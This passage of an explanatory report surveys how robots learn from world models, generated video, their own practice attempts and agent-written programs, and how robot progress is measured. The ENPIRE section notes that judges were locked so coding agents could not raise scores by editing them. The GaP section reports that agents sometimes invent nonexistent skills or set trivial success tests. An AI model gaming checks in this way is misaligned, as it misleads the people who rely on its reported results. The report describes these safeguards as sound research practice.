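| Physics simulator | Shapes, weights, friction and motor commands | Equations for forces and motion |
| Ordinary video generator | A text prompt, often with a first image | Patterns learned from video |
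| World model | A first image and an action for each moment | Patterns learned from video and actions |

A world model and a video generator can share most of their weights, but a user can control a world model more precisely. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RynnWorld-Latent* that "pick up the cup" fits many different movements, and that text is a poor way to ask for the same movement with the gripper closing slightly earlier. A world model should also show what happens when the robot reaches for the cup and misses. Many researchers use the term more loosely to include text-prompted generators.

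Unlike a simulator, a world model produces only images and no record of where each object is, so a person or another model has to judge whether the robot succeeded.

### DreamGen's four steps

*DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a text-prompted video generator to make demonstrations of tasks that nobody had performed with the robot. Its method has four steps, illustrated here with a task such as pouring water.

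The researchers first fine-tune the generator on recordings of the robot under remote control, so that it learns what this robot looks like and how its joints move. To preserve what the generator learned from internet video, they train a small set of added weights and leave the original weights unchanged.

Researchers then give the generator a photo of the robot in front of a bottle and the instruction to pour. It produces a video of the robot pouring, but the video contains no motor commands.

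To recover the commands, the researchers train an inverse dynamics model, which takes two images and estimates the actions that led from one to the other. This is the reverse of a world model, which predicts the next image from an action. If the gripper is 2 centimetres further left in the later image, the inverse dynamics model outputs commands that would have moved it there. It can learn this from the original robot recordings, which contain both images and commands. The researchers then run it through the generated video to label every moment.

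Finally, they train a policy on the generated images and estimated commands, as they would on ordinary demonstrations.

Jang and colleagues first tested whether generated video helps with tasks that already have a few real demonstrations. They used 10 to 25 real demonstrations per task and added 40 to 300 generated ones. The tasks included folding towels, wiping up liquid and using a hammer. The table shows average success rates for GR00T N1, a robot policy from NVIDIA.

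| Robot | Tasks | Real data only | With generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid | 4 | 37% | 46.4% |
| Franka arm | 3 | 23% | 37% |
| SO-100 arm | 2 | 21% | 45.5% |

A harder test was whether the humanoid could learn behaviours missing from its data. The generator's robot recordings were 2,884 demonstrations of picking up and placing objects in one laboratory. The researchers generated 50 videos for each of 14 new behaviours, such as ironing a shirt, and trained the policy on those videos alone. It scored 43.2 per cent on average, compared with 11.2 per cent for the same policy trained on the real pick-and-place recordings. On 13 tasks in unfamiliar places, it scored 28.5 per cent and the policy trained on real recordings scored zero.

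These scores include partial credit. Picking up the bottle counts as half a success at pouring, which is how the comparison policy scored 40 per cent without any training in pouring. Generated video raised that score only to 55 per cent. The score for hitting a keyboard rose from 0 to 90 per cent, but the score for closing a lunchbox rose only from 0 to 10 per cent.

Generating video takes a lot of computation. One set of 240,000 samples for a simulated kitchen took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of processor time per sample. In the simulated tests, the success rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of videos, so each doubling of the data added about the same number of percentage points but took twice as much computation as the previous doubling.

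### Learning actions from human video

An inverse dynamics model needs some recordings with known commands. Videos of people don't include commands, and a human hand doesn't have a gripper's controls. A latent action is a short list of numbers that describes what changed between two frames without referring to any particular body.

Gao and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, trained a network in two halves to find these numbers. The encoder sees two consecutive frames, f and f′, and compresses the difference into a list z of 32 numbers. The decoder sees only f and z and has to reconstruct f′. Training minimises

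L = −log p(f′ | f, z) + β × D( q(z | f, f′) ‖ p(z) )

The first term falls as the reconstruction improves. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, discourages the encoder from storing unnecessary detail in z. Since the decoder already has the first frame, movement is the most useful information to store in z. A hand and a gripper that both push a cup to the left can then have similar latent actions. Latent actions can also encode changes unrelated to the hand, such as camera movement.

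The researchers trained their world model, DreamDojo, on 44,711 hours of video of people, using these latent actions as its controls. Of those hours, 43,827 were crowdsourced recordings of everyday activities at home, at work and in shops. They then replaced the layer that reads the latent actions with one that reads a particular robot's commands, and continued training on recordings of that robot.

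To test whether latent actions help, they pretrained versions on two smaller collections and compared predicted video with real video of a humanoid handling unfamiliar objects. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, which rise as pixel errors shrink.

| Pretraining on human video | Laboratory collection | EgoDex collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | 19.95 |
| Video without actions | 20.80 | 19.92 |
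| Video with latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| Video with hand movements measured by special equipment | 20.96 | 20.47 |

On EgoDex, training on video without actions didn't help, while latent actions gave three-quarters of the gain from measured hand movements. The effect is modest, though, as a rise of 0.39 decibels corresponds to roughly 9 per cent less squared error per pixel.

Adding the crowdsourced video increased the human video about fiftyfold but helped even less on this measure. With the same number of training steps, scores on four test sets improved by only 0.02 to 0.08 decibels. Pixel error can be low even when the physics is wrong, since a cup that passes through a table may change few pixels. Twelve volunteers compared videos from the finished model with videos from the same generator without human-video pretraining and preferred the finished model's physics 62.5 per cent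 of the time. A version with seven times as many parameters won 73.5 per cent of its comparisons.

### Testing policies and practising in imagined scenes

Besides making training data, a world model can serve as a simulator for testing or training a policy. In a test, the policy receives a generated image and chooses an action, and the world model then generates the next image. This repeats until the attempt ends, and a person scores the video.

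Gao and colleagues tested successive versions of one fruit-packing policy this way, using 20 arrangements of fruit. Success rates in DreamDojo and on the real robot correlated at 0.995, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. As in the simulated tests of the SO-101 arm, the ranking was reliable but the success rates were often too high, here because the model was poor at generating subtle failures. A high correlation doesn't rule out this error, because adding 20 percentage points to every DreamDojo success rate would leave the correlation unchanged.

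Different policies are harder to compare. In *DexTouch-WM*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a world model that predicts both video and touch for a robot hand, and used it to test three policies on four tasks, including placing shoes and stacking bowls. They adapted one version with 200 robot recordings per task, and another with 100 robot recordings and 100 human demonstrations. The table shows average scores, where 1 means complete success.

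| Policy | Real robot | World model, robot data | World model, robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-1 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| π0.5 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| X-VLA | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The version adapted only with robot data ranked π0.5 slightly above FTP-1, although FTP-1 was clearly better on the real robot. On the shoe task, it gave π0.5 a score of 0.95, compared with a real score of 0.45. The mixed version ranked the three policies correctly by average score but still greatly overstated the reliability of the two better ones. The experiment covered only three policies with ten trials per task, too few to show which version evaluates policies better in general.

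Practice inside the world model is riskier, because the policy adapts to the model's mistakes. If the world model sometimes shows a cup sticking to an open gripper, reinforcement learning can teach the policy to leave the gripper open. *WorldSample* (2026) describes a way to limit this risk. The world model generates variations on movements that the real robot has tried, and a separate reward model scores the imagined results. The robot also keeps making real attempts, which train both the policy and the world model.

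### Replacing or adding to real demonstrations

Qin and colleagues also tested how well generated recordings replace real ones. They trained each policy on 200 real recordings per task, then trained it again on 100 real and 100 generated ones. The scores below are averages over four tasks on the real robot.

| Policy | 200 real | Half generated, world model with robot data | Half generated, world model with robot and human data |
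|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| π0.5 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| X-VLA | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. With data from the first world model, X-VLA's score rose from 0.50 to 0.68 on the shoe task but fell from 0.60 to 0.30 on placing a phone on a stand. With data from the second model, it failed every attempt to stand a bottle upright, a task on which it had scored 0.60. Qin and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of generated data depends on the policy and the task.

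The experiment doesn't show how much the generated half contributed, because the researchers didn't train any policy on the 100 real recordings alone. Each generated recording reused the starting images and motor commands of a real one, and the world model supplied only the later images and touch readings. This method therefore wouldn't have saved anyone the work of steering the robot.

Zhao and colleagues, a team led from Alibaba, supplemented real data with generated data. They used a method they call digital teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot that exists only in generated video while a computer records the commands and images. This still takes a person's time but doesn't need a physical robot.

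The other method starts with a video of a person. An image editor replaces the hands in the first frame with the robot's, and the world model continues the video using latent actions from the original. A separate program converts the person's movements into robot commands. After filtering, this produced about 800 hours of recordings. The table shows π0.5's success rates in 35 real trials per task.

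| Training data | Place a plate | Wipe a plate | Serve a steak | Clear plates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 83% | 77% | 40% | 46% |
| Digital teleoperation only | 57% | 54% | 29% | 31% |
| Real and digital teleoperation | 91% | 91% | 54% | 57% |
| 800 generated hours, then real | 94% | 97% | 60% | 69% |

Adding generated data improved results on all four tasks, but training on digital teleoperation data alone gave worse results than training on real data on every task. The policy with 800 extra hours also received more training, and Zhao and colleagues say their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the generated data's quality from the effects of its quantity or the additional computation.

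An earlier system, *RynnWorld-Teleop* (2026), provides a better control for this by comparing generated recordings with recoloured copies of real recordings, using a matched budget. Generated data did better in seven of the eight combinations of task and policy that were not ties. If the two kinds of data were equally good and the eight results were independent, a result at least that favourable to generated data would occur about 4 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the generated content itself helps.

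### Checking generated movements in a simulator

A generated video can show a robot completing a task with movements that would actually fail. *Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the gripper is in the wrong place but the video shows the task succeeding. The same movements failed when run in a physics simulator.

Their method uses this kind of replay as a filter. It reconstructs the objects and camera position from a few photos, and a language model writes programs that perform the task in simulation. Running these programs produces 100 to 150 recordings per task, which train the video generator and the inverse dynamics model. To keep simulated scenery out of the generated videos, the researchers hide everything in the recordings except the robot and the objects it handles. The generator then makes new videos from realistic starting images. The inverse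 dynamics model recovers the commands from these videos, the simulator runs them, and only successful attempts enter the policy's training data.

The table shows π0.5's average success rate on seven real tasks, with 20 trials per task. The unfamiliar settings had different backgrounds, surfaces or lighting.

| Training data per task | Familiar setting | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated recordings | 9% | not reported |
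| 50 real demonstrations | 64% | 16% |
| 50 generated and checked | 55% | 49% |
| A few real and 50 generated | 66% | not reported |

The researchers varied the backgrounds and lighting in the generated data but not in the real demonstrations, which makes the result in unfamiliar settings less surprising. Editing the real recordings in the same way might have closed part of the gap. The 9 per cent for simulation is also a weak baseline, since Ai2's MolmoBot handled real objects well after training only in simulation, on much more varied scenes.

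The filter had a large effect. The average success rate fell from 55 to 42 per cent when a fifth of the training recordings hadn't passed the replay, and to 24 per cent when half hadn't. Having fewer good examples may explain part of the fall. The researchers increased the amount of generated data on two tasks, and the benefit levelled off at about 150 recordings.

The simulator provides a check that is independent of the video generator, but a grasp that would fail on a real cup can still pass if the simulated cup has too much friction.

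### Whether the method is circular

A video generator can help train a robot to pour only if it can already depict pouring correctly. If it needs recordings of the robot pouring to do that, a developer could train the policy directly on those recordings.

The objection is partly right, because general video alone isn't enough. Jang and colleagues gave four video generators a starting image of the humanoid and an instruction. Without fine-tuning, three of them almost never produced a video that followed the instruction. Videos from the fourth, NVIDIA's Cosmos, followed it in up to 32 per cent of cases when graded by one model, but in no more than 6 per cent when graded by another. Zhao and colleagues also adapted their world model using 3,850 recordings of their robots, covering six tasks.

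But the robot recordings don't have to show the skill. Human graders judged that the best generator, after fine-tuning on 100 recordings of the humanoid, followed instructions for new behaviours in about 75 per cent of its videos. In the policy experiments, the generator's robot recordings showed only picking up and placing objects. The generator combined what it had learned about the robot's arms from those recordings with what it had learned about irons, bottles and vacuum cleaners from internet video. The information about pouring came from other people's recordings of the physical world, so it was new to the robot even though nobody had recorded the robot pouring.

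The objection remains strong for skills that ordinary video rarely shows. DreamDojo was worse at uncommon actions such as slapping and fast waving, and connecting an unusual part in a factory would probably raise the same problem. Jang and colleagues also describe their tasks as relatively simple.

### What video leaves out

A camera doesn't record how hard the fingers press, so gripping a rigid cup with 3 newtons can look the same as gripping it with 5. Qin and colleagues point out that similar-looking movements can involve different pressure, slipping or the start of a jam, especially when the hand hides the object. An inverse dynamics model that uses only images therefore can't reliably recover the force.

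Converting human movements into robot commands creates a related problem. Zhao and colleagues used one process to generate the images in their 800 hours of data and another to calculate the commands. They matched the timing of the two, but warn that the commands might still not have caused what the images show. For example, the video might show a robot lifting a full pan when the recorded commands would have let the pan slip.

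Touch sensors can supply some of what is missing. Qin and colleagues had people perform 50 everyday tasks in gloves with pressure sensors and put the same arrangement of sensors on a robot hand. They kept the robot data at five hours and added human data from different tasks. The table shows how well the world model predicted where the robot hand would be touching something, on a scale from 0 to 1.

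| Hours of human data | Contact score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.71 |

Human touch data therefore helped predict robot touch even on different tasks, although ten hours of data made almost no difference. Between 50 and 100 hours, video predictions improved little, but contact predictions kept improving. *DexTacWAM* (2026) suggests that training a model to predict touch together with video works better on tasks such as using tongs than just giving a policy touch readings as an extra input.

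Someone still has to wear the gloves to collect touch data, and Qin and colleagues' 100 hours of it are only about 0.2 per cent as long as the human video used for DreamDojo.

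## Robots that learn from their own attempts

Simulators only approximate the friction, weight and contact forces of real objects, and cameras don't record them. A robot that practises on real objects can therefore collect information that no existing model has, but only in real time.

### What one attempt costs

To practice without a person, a robot repeatedly resets the scene and attempts the task, and a sensor, program or model judges each result. After enough attempts, a computer updates the policy, either by training it to imitate the successes or by using the reinforcement learning described earlier for language models. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy.

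| Step | What replaces the person | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | A program or second policy that puts objects back | Robot time, and a halt whenever it fails |
| Attempt | The current policy | Robot time, wear and breakages |
| Judgement | A sensor, program or vision–language model | Little time, but its errors enter the training |
| Update | A training program | Computation, which can overlap with practice |

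Suppose that putting a cup on a shelf takes 30 seconds and the reset takes another 30. A robot running 20 hours a day makes 1,200 attempts. If one reset in a hundred fails, perhaps because the cup rolled out of reach, somebody has to help 12 times a day. With 100 robots, somebody has to help once a minute.

A sensor in the shelf could check this task directly. For tasks without such a check, developers can show camera images to a vision-language model and ask whether the robot has finished, or how much is left to do. The model's accuracy depends on the task, the camera and the question. In the DreamGen experiments, two models gave very different grades to the same generator's videos.

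Even finding the right object can be difficult. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether an image model called SAM 3 could outline 20 named objects in simulated kitchens. It outlined 10 correctly in low-resolution images and 14 at higher resolutions. When a coding agent reworded the names, the best result rose to 17. A judge that relies on these outlines can give the wrong verdict because it is evaluating the wrong object.

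A judge's mistakes matter more as the robot improves. The table assumes a judge that mislabels 5 per cent of successes and 5 per cent of failures.

| True success rate | Success rate according to the judge | Share of "failures" that were successes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 32% |
| 99% | 94% | 84% |

A judge accurate enough to train a weak policy may be useless for a strong one, because most of the strong policy's attempts that it penalises are good.

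### From RoboCat to π*0.6

RoboCat, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, was an early example of a general robot model trained partly on its own attempts. For each new task, people recorded 100 to 1,000 demonstrations. A copy of the model trained on them and then practised the task about 10,000 times, and its attempts were added to the training data for the next version of the general model. The first version succeeded 36 per cent of the time on unfamiliar tasks after 500 demonstrations of each, and a later version more than doubled that rate. The later version had also trained on a wider range of tasks, so it is unclear from these rates how much of the improvement came from the robot's own attempts.

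In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* used a model to measure progress. The model first learns from demonstrations both to act and to predict how many steps remain. During practice, each action earns

reward = predicted steps remaining before − predicted steps remaining after

If the prediction falls from 40 to 37, the reward is 3. If the robot knocks the cup over and the prediction rises from 40 to 60, the reward is −20. A prediction near zero counts as success. The researchers found that this kind of practice used robot time more efficiently than collecting more demonstrations. In one test, a robot that had seen demonstrations only with blocks learned to push a banana, which turns as it moves. The judge is a copy of the model being trained, so it isn't an outside check, although the images it judges come from the real world.

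Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, also from 2025, learned from demonstrations, its own attempts, and corrections by people who took control when it made mistakes. People marked attempts as successes or failures, and a second model learned to predict how soon the robot would succeed. The training program used these predictions to label actions as better or worse than expected. π*0.6 learned to produce either kind of action depending on the label, and in use it is given the "better" label.

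The company reported that this more than doubled the hourly completion rate on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. Reducing failures from 20 to 10 per cent, for example, raises the success rate by only 10 percentage points but doubles the average number of attempts between failures. Xiao and colleagues cite the system as an example of training that still depends on people to collect data, reset scenes and adjust the method.

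### ENPIRE's eight robots

Xiao and colleagues at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley gave much of that work to coding agents, language models that write and run programs. They used eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, one graphics processor and its own agent.

The agents first had to make each task repeatable. People supplied a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and specified how accurately and quickly results had to be judged. An agent then wrote one program to reset the scene and another, the judge, to assess the result, and revised both in response to human feedback. For inserting a pin, the judge combined the camera view, the gripper's height and an estimate of force. For fastening a zip tie, two cameras had to show the strap passing through the head. The researchers then locked these programs so the agents couldn't raise their scores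 by changing the judge.

In the second stage, the agents worked without human help. They read research papers, edited the training code, ran policies on the robots and studied the recordings. They could use imitation, reinforcement learning, hand-written rules or a mixture. They copied successful changes from each other through Git, a system for sharing code. The gripper's force was limited, so a misaligned attempt stalled instead of breaking something.

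The four main tasks were pushing a T-shaped block into a marked position (Push-T), putting pins into 4-millimetre holes, seating a graphics card in its socket, and cutting a zip tie with scissors. Resets often placed the robot at the start of the hardest part of a task. In the pin task, for example, the pin could start above the hole, so the results mostly measure insertion, not the whole job of fetching and placing a pin.

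The widely reported 99 per cent success rate allows up to eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded only 44 per cent of the time on each would reach the same figure:

1 − (1 − 0.44)⁸ ≈ 0.99

The robot can see what went wrong and correct it, so the tries are not independent and 44 per cent is an illustration, not an estimate. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes is part of being reliable. That is reasonable when a failed try wastes a few seconds, but less so when it could damage the part.

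For pin insertion, the agents had to achieve 50 successes in a row. A policy with a true success rate of 94 per cent would manage this about one time in twenty, and the agents could keep testing until a policy passed.

| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight robots | Robot hours, one robot | Robot hours, eight robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | about 5 hours | about 2 hours | 5 | 16 |
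| Pin insertion | over 1.5 hours | about 40 minutes | over 1.5 | 5.3 |

The last two columns show elapsed time multiplied by the number of robots. They include time when a robot stood idle while its agent read logs or wrote code, and the idle share grew with fleet size. Eight agents also used far more than eight times as many tokens per minute as one agent, partly because they summarised each other's work. Building the resets and judges took separate, one-time work.

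A few ideas produced most of the progress. In one pin-insertion run in NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project, the agents tried more than 80 ideas. The best, a penalty for straying too far from demonstrated behaviour, raised the team's average best success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Later adjustments added 0.4 to 1.3 points each as the rate approached its ceiling. A chart on the project page also shows a 12.5-point gain from a step labelled only "re-evaluate". If that step retested an existing policy, some of the apparent progress came from measurement rather than improved skill.

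The researchers compared three agents: OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5), Anthropic's Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Moonshot's Kimi Code (Kimi K2.6). All three solved Push-T in simulation, Codex and Claude Code in about two hours and Kimi Code in twice that time, but two failed on the real robot. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* reports that Codex did best in most cases.

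The software around the model also mattered. On an easier version of Push-T, Opus 4.7 in Codex was the least efficient combination tested. Codex with GPT-5.5 first succeeded after 55 minutes when it could view images directly, but took 99 minutes when it relied on a separate model's descriptions of them. That fell to 72 minutes with no image descriptions at all, because it could work out much of what had happened from other logged data.

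ENPIRE automated the search for a good training method once people had helped turn the task into something a program could repeat and score. People chose the tasks, built the stations, set the safety limits, recorded the examples, and approved the resets and judges. The training system could also mix human demonstrations into each batch.

### Mistaking luck for improvement

An agent that tries dozens of changes will sometimes keep one that looked better only by chance. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) studied this problem with AgenticRobotics, a system in which a main agent plans each round and other agents carry it out. All the experiments were in simulation.

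In one campaign, the system tried to raise a small robot policy's success rate from a reported 55 per cent to more than 70 per cent. It completed 27 rounds in five days. In round 2, a policy made by combining the weights of earlier ones scored 63 per cent, and no later round scored higher. But in repeated tests totalling 1,200 attempts, that policy succeeded only 56.5 per cent of the time. A score from 100 attempts typically differs from the true rate by about 5 percentage points, and Yu calculated that the best of 27 such scores would be 9.8 points too high on average.

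Yu then tested several ways of choosing among eight checkpoints, copies of a policy saved at different points in training. For each method that used scores, Yu chose a checkpoint based on results from five tasks and measured that checkpoint on five others.

| Way of choosing | Success on the other tasks |
|---|---|
| Take the last checkpoint | 60.0% |
| Random search | 54.4% |
| Take the best observed score | 54.0% |
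| AgenticRobotics, test designed for repeated checks | 53.9% |
| AgenticRobotics, 8-point margin | 51.8% |
| AgenticRobotics, 12-point margin | 50.0% |

The first method, which the paper calls "human", follows a fixed rule rather than a person's judgement. It did better because the last checkpoint happened to be the best available, while a different one scored best on the five tasks used for selection. If training had damaged the policy near the end, the rule would probably have done badly. The comparison covers only one training run, so it can't show which method is better in general.

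The 12-point margin worked as designed, letting through only 0.001 false improvements per run, compared with 0.067 for the test designed for repeated checks. However, a strict margin also rules out real gains that are too small to distinguish from luck, which is a serious drawback for a loop that improves in small steps.

### Policies written as programs

A coding agent can also write the robot's policy itself as an ordinary program. *Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software* (Kuroki, Kawaharazuka and Tang, 2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI and the University of Tokyo, tested this on four simulated kitchen tasks. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, received ten demonstrations per task and wrote a program that chose each movement based on the latest observations. It revised the program four times using results from ten practice scenes. The researchers kept the version that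 did best on ten other scenes and tested it on 30 new ones.

| Task | First program | Selected program |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off a tap | 33.3% | 56.7% |
| Open a drawer | 3.3% | 70.0% |
| Move an object to the sink | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Turn on a microwave | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Average | 28.3% | 64.2% |

The selected programs, which run without calling the model, also did better than GPT-6 Astra controlling the simulated robot directly. Direct control succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time and needed about 53 model calls per attempt.

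The simulator gave the programs a label for each pixel showing which object it belonged to. In a smaller test, removing these labels lowered the average from 65 to 35 per cent. A physical robot would have to get them from an image model, which would make errors like those of SAM 3.

The team also ran programs on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid after a different agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, had refined them in simulation. The programs used only information that the robot's sensors and an image model could supply. The robot succeeded in 11 of 15 trials, each of which involved closing a drawer, closing a refrigerator door, or walking to a target and stopping. People adjusted settings such as target distances before the trials, and an existing controller handled the robot's balance and body movements.

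Improvement on one task can help with others. Kuroki and colleagues had the agent write programs for nine new simulated tasks. When it could consult the four selected programs, its average success rate was 57.0 per cent, compared with 45.2 per cent with no examples and 41.5 per cent with the unimproved first versions. Each average comes from three runs whose results varied by about 8 to 10 points, so the advantage over having no examples is uncertain. However, the agent did better with the improved programs than with the first versions in all three runs.

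*GaP*, short for Graph-as-Policy (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), gives agents a more structured way to write programs. The agents build a graph of small programs, or nodes, that each do one job, such as finding a box or planning a grasp. They assemble the graph from a library of 51 skills, run it in simulation and change the parts that fail. The finished graph runs on the robot without the agents. Coding agents sometimes invent skills that don't exist or set themselves trivial success tests, so the system separates writing the graph from testing it.

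The agents try to increase both the success rate and throughput, which is the success rate divided by the time per attempt. These goals can conflict, and which matters more depends on how serious a failure is. A graph that takes 30 seconds per attempt and succeeds 90 per cent of the time completes 108 tasks an hour, while one that takes 40 seconds and succeeds 99 per cent of the time completes 89.

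Chen and colleagues report that GaP has significantly higher success rates than general-purpose policies such as π0.5. But GaP is built for jobs in which the robot and workspace stay the same and developers know the objects' shapes and range of positions in advance. Many warehouse jobs meet these conditions, but tidying an unfamiliar kitchen does not.

Agents can also build the simulator. In *I changed my mind about world models*, Lorica (2026) describes an experiment reported by Ken Goldberg, a UC Berkeley roboticist who worked on ENPIRE and GaP. Given a physics engine and a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar with a sponge, a model built a simulation of the scene. Agents used the simulation to improve the robot's program before running it on the real robot. In one trial, the robot pushed the bar over because the video did not reliably indicate the bar's mass.

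The bar's mass affects whether a push tips it over, but bars of different mass can look identical on video until one tips. Suppose the bar stands on a base 6 centimetres wide and the sponge pushes it sideways with 3 newtons, 20 centimetres above the table. The push produces a turning force of 3 × 0.20 = 0.6 newton-metres. The weight of a 3-kilogram bar resists with up to 3 × 9.81 × 0.03, or about 0.88 newton-metres, so the bar stays up. A 1-kilogram bar resists with only 0.29 newton-metres, so it falls.

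Tests on working robots can catch such mistakes, but they take time. Lorica also relays an account from Ambi Robotics, whose robots handle parcels in warehouses. Its agents analysed 500 events from normal operation and developed three possible fixes in about ten hours. The company tested them on robots in customers' warehouses for ten days. Two lowered throughput, while the third raised it by 4.2 packages an hour. Ambi says it installed that fix on 30 per cent of its American fleet. Since the company picked the best of three results, the measured gain may be somewhat too high. If the agents had worked ten times as fast, the whole process would have been less than 4 per cent shorter.

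### What more robots can shorten

If 100 robots each run 20 hours a day, they produce

100 × 20 × 365 = 730,000 robot hours a year

That is 83 years of continuous operation, or about 44 million attempts at one a minute, and about 73 times the 10,000 hours of real data used to train π0.5. A large company could collect this much, since Ambi Robotics expects its whole fleet to pass 500,000 hours of commercial operation by the end of 2026. But simulation is much easier to expand. The 100 robots would average 83 hours of experience per hour, slightly less than the 88 hours of usable recordings per hour that Ai2 generated with 100 graphics processors.

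The Robot Report describes Goldberg's argument that a "100,000-year data gap" will stop robots from gaining skills as quickly as chatbots gained fluency. Collecting 100,000 years of experience would take the 100 robots 1,200 years, or 120,000 robots one year. The 100,000-year figure is based on a comparison with language models and does not measure how much experience robots need. Simulation, video or better use of each attempt could reduce the amount robots have to collect.

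Adding robots makes a round of learning much shorter only while collecting attempts takes up most of the round. For example, if each round needs 10,000 one-minute attempts followed by six hours of training, one robot takes about 173 hours to complete a round. With 100 robots, a round takes about 7.7 hours, and adding more can save at most 1.7 hours because training still takes six.

| Robots | Practice | Training | Whole round |
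|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 hours | 6 hours | 173 hours |
| 10 | 16.7 hours | 6 hours | 22.7 hours |
| 100 | 1.7 hours | 6 hours | 7.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.2 hours | 6 hours | 6.2 hours |

The last tenfold increase in robots saves only an hour and a half. ENPIRE's results show a similar limit, with eight robots only about two and a half times as fast as one. If its search times consisted of a fixed part and a part that the robots shared equally, about 1.6 hours of the Push-T search would remain however many robots took part, but two fleet sizes are too few to test that formula.

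Running robots in parallel is more useful for testing. Reducing the typical error in a success rate from 5 points to 1 takes about 2,500 attempts instead of 100. At one attempt per minute, 2,500 attempts take 42 hours on one robot and 25 minutes on 100 robots. A large fleet can also practise in many rooms at once, which gives it more varied experience than one robot would collect in the same number of hours.

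A larger fleet doesn't remove every delay. An attempt that depends on the result of an earlier one has to wait for that result, and a policy can't learn from next week's deliveries until they happen. Running 100 grippers for ten hours each gives 1,000 hours of use, but it doesn't show how one gripper performs after 1,000 hours of wear.

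## How progress in robotics is measured

Published success rates for robots in 2026 range from about 12 to 99 per cent. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cited a finding from Stanford's AI Index that humanoid robots fail at roughly 88 per cent of household tasks. Machine Heart's *Generalist’s GEN-1 Robot Model Achieves 99% Task Success and Emergent Physical Reasoning* reported a 99 per cent success rate for a model from the start-up Generalist. The two figures cover different robots and tasks, so comparing them can't show how fast robots are improving.

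To forecast progress in robotics, a forecaster would need results on the same tasks at regular intervals, with objects and places the robot hasn't trained on, and enough attempts to tell a real change from luck. Researchers can give every new language model the same set of questions, but *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains why this doesn't work for robots. A fixed dataset can test whether a policy predicts the next recorded action, but not whether it corrects the small errors that accumulate on a real robot. Testing for that requires a physical robot and someone to reset the scene, and the result depends on the motors and sensors as well as the policy.

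### What a small number of trials can show

If a robot's true success rate is p, it succeeds n times in a row with probability pⁿ. The lowest rate that would produce such a streak at least 5 per cent of the time is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 successes in 20 tries, the lower bound on the true success rate is 86 per cent. *Physical AI* (2026) gives 83.2 per cent for the same result because it uses a stricter, two-sided interval.

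Long tasks need much higher reliability at each step than short ones. If a task has 50 independent steps and each works 99 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the lowest compatible rate.

| Successes without a failure | Lowest compatible success rate | Chance of completing 50 steps at that rate |
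|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | almost 0% |
| 20 | 86% | 0.06% |
| 50 | 94% | 5% |
| 100 | 97% | 22% |
| 300 | 99% | 61% |

A developer would therefore need about 300 attempts at a step, with no failures, to support a claim of 99 per cent success. In practice the steps aren't independent, and a robot that notices it has dropped a spoon can pick it up again, so a long task may go better than the last column suggests.

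Comparing two policies takes even more trials. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one requires about 356 independent trials of each policy. With only 20 trials each, a policy that scores 18 points higher still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse one, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). Giving partial credit reduces the number of trials needed, because a graded score contains more information than a pass or fail. In one example from the same survey, 18 graded trials established a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials.

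Repeating a test on the same objects doesn't show how a robot handles new ones. Suppose a robot tries to pick up each of five unfamiliar mugs 20 times, and always succeeds with four and always fails with the fifth. If all 100 attempts count as independent, the Wilson formula, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for its ten-trial tests, gives a 95 per cent interval of 71 to 87 per cent for the success rate. But a claim about mugs in general has a sample of only five, which gives an interval of 38 to 96 per cent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a similar problem in continuous factory tests, where each job starts from the state the previous one left.

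### Epoch AI's review of 14 tasks

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the state of robotics for Epoch AI in February. They defined 14 tasks and graded the best robot they could find for each, whatever its design. They excluded robots that follow scripts or rely on remote control.

| Grade | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
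| Significant limits in lab | Robots have individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots work in limited real settings | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
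| Production deployment | Robots have proven commercial value | Picking and placing varied items, navigating underwater |

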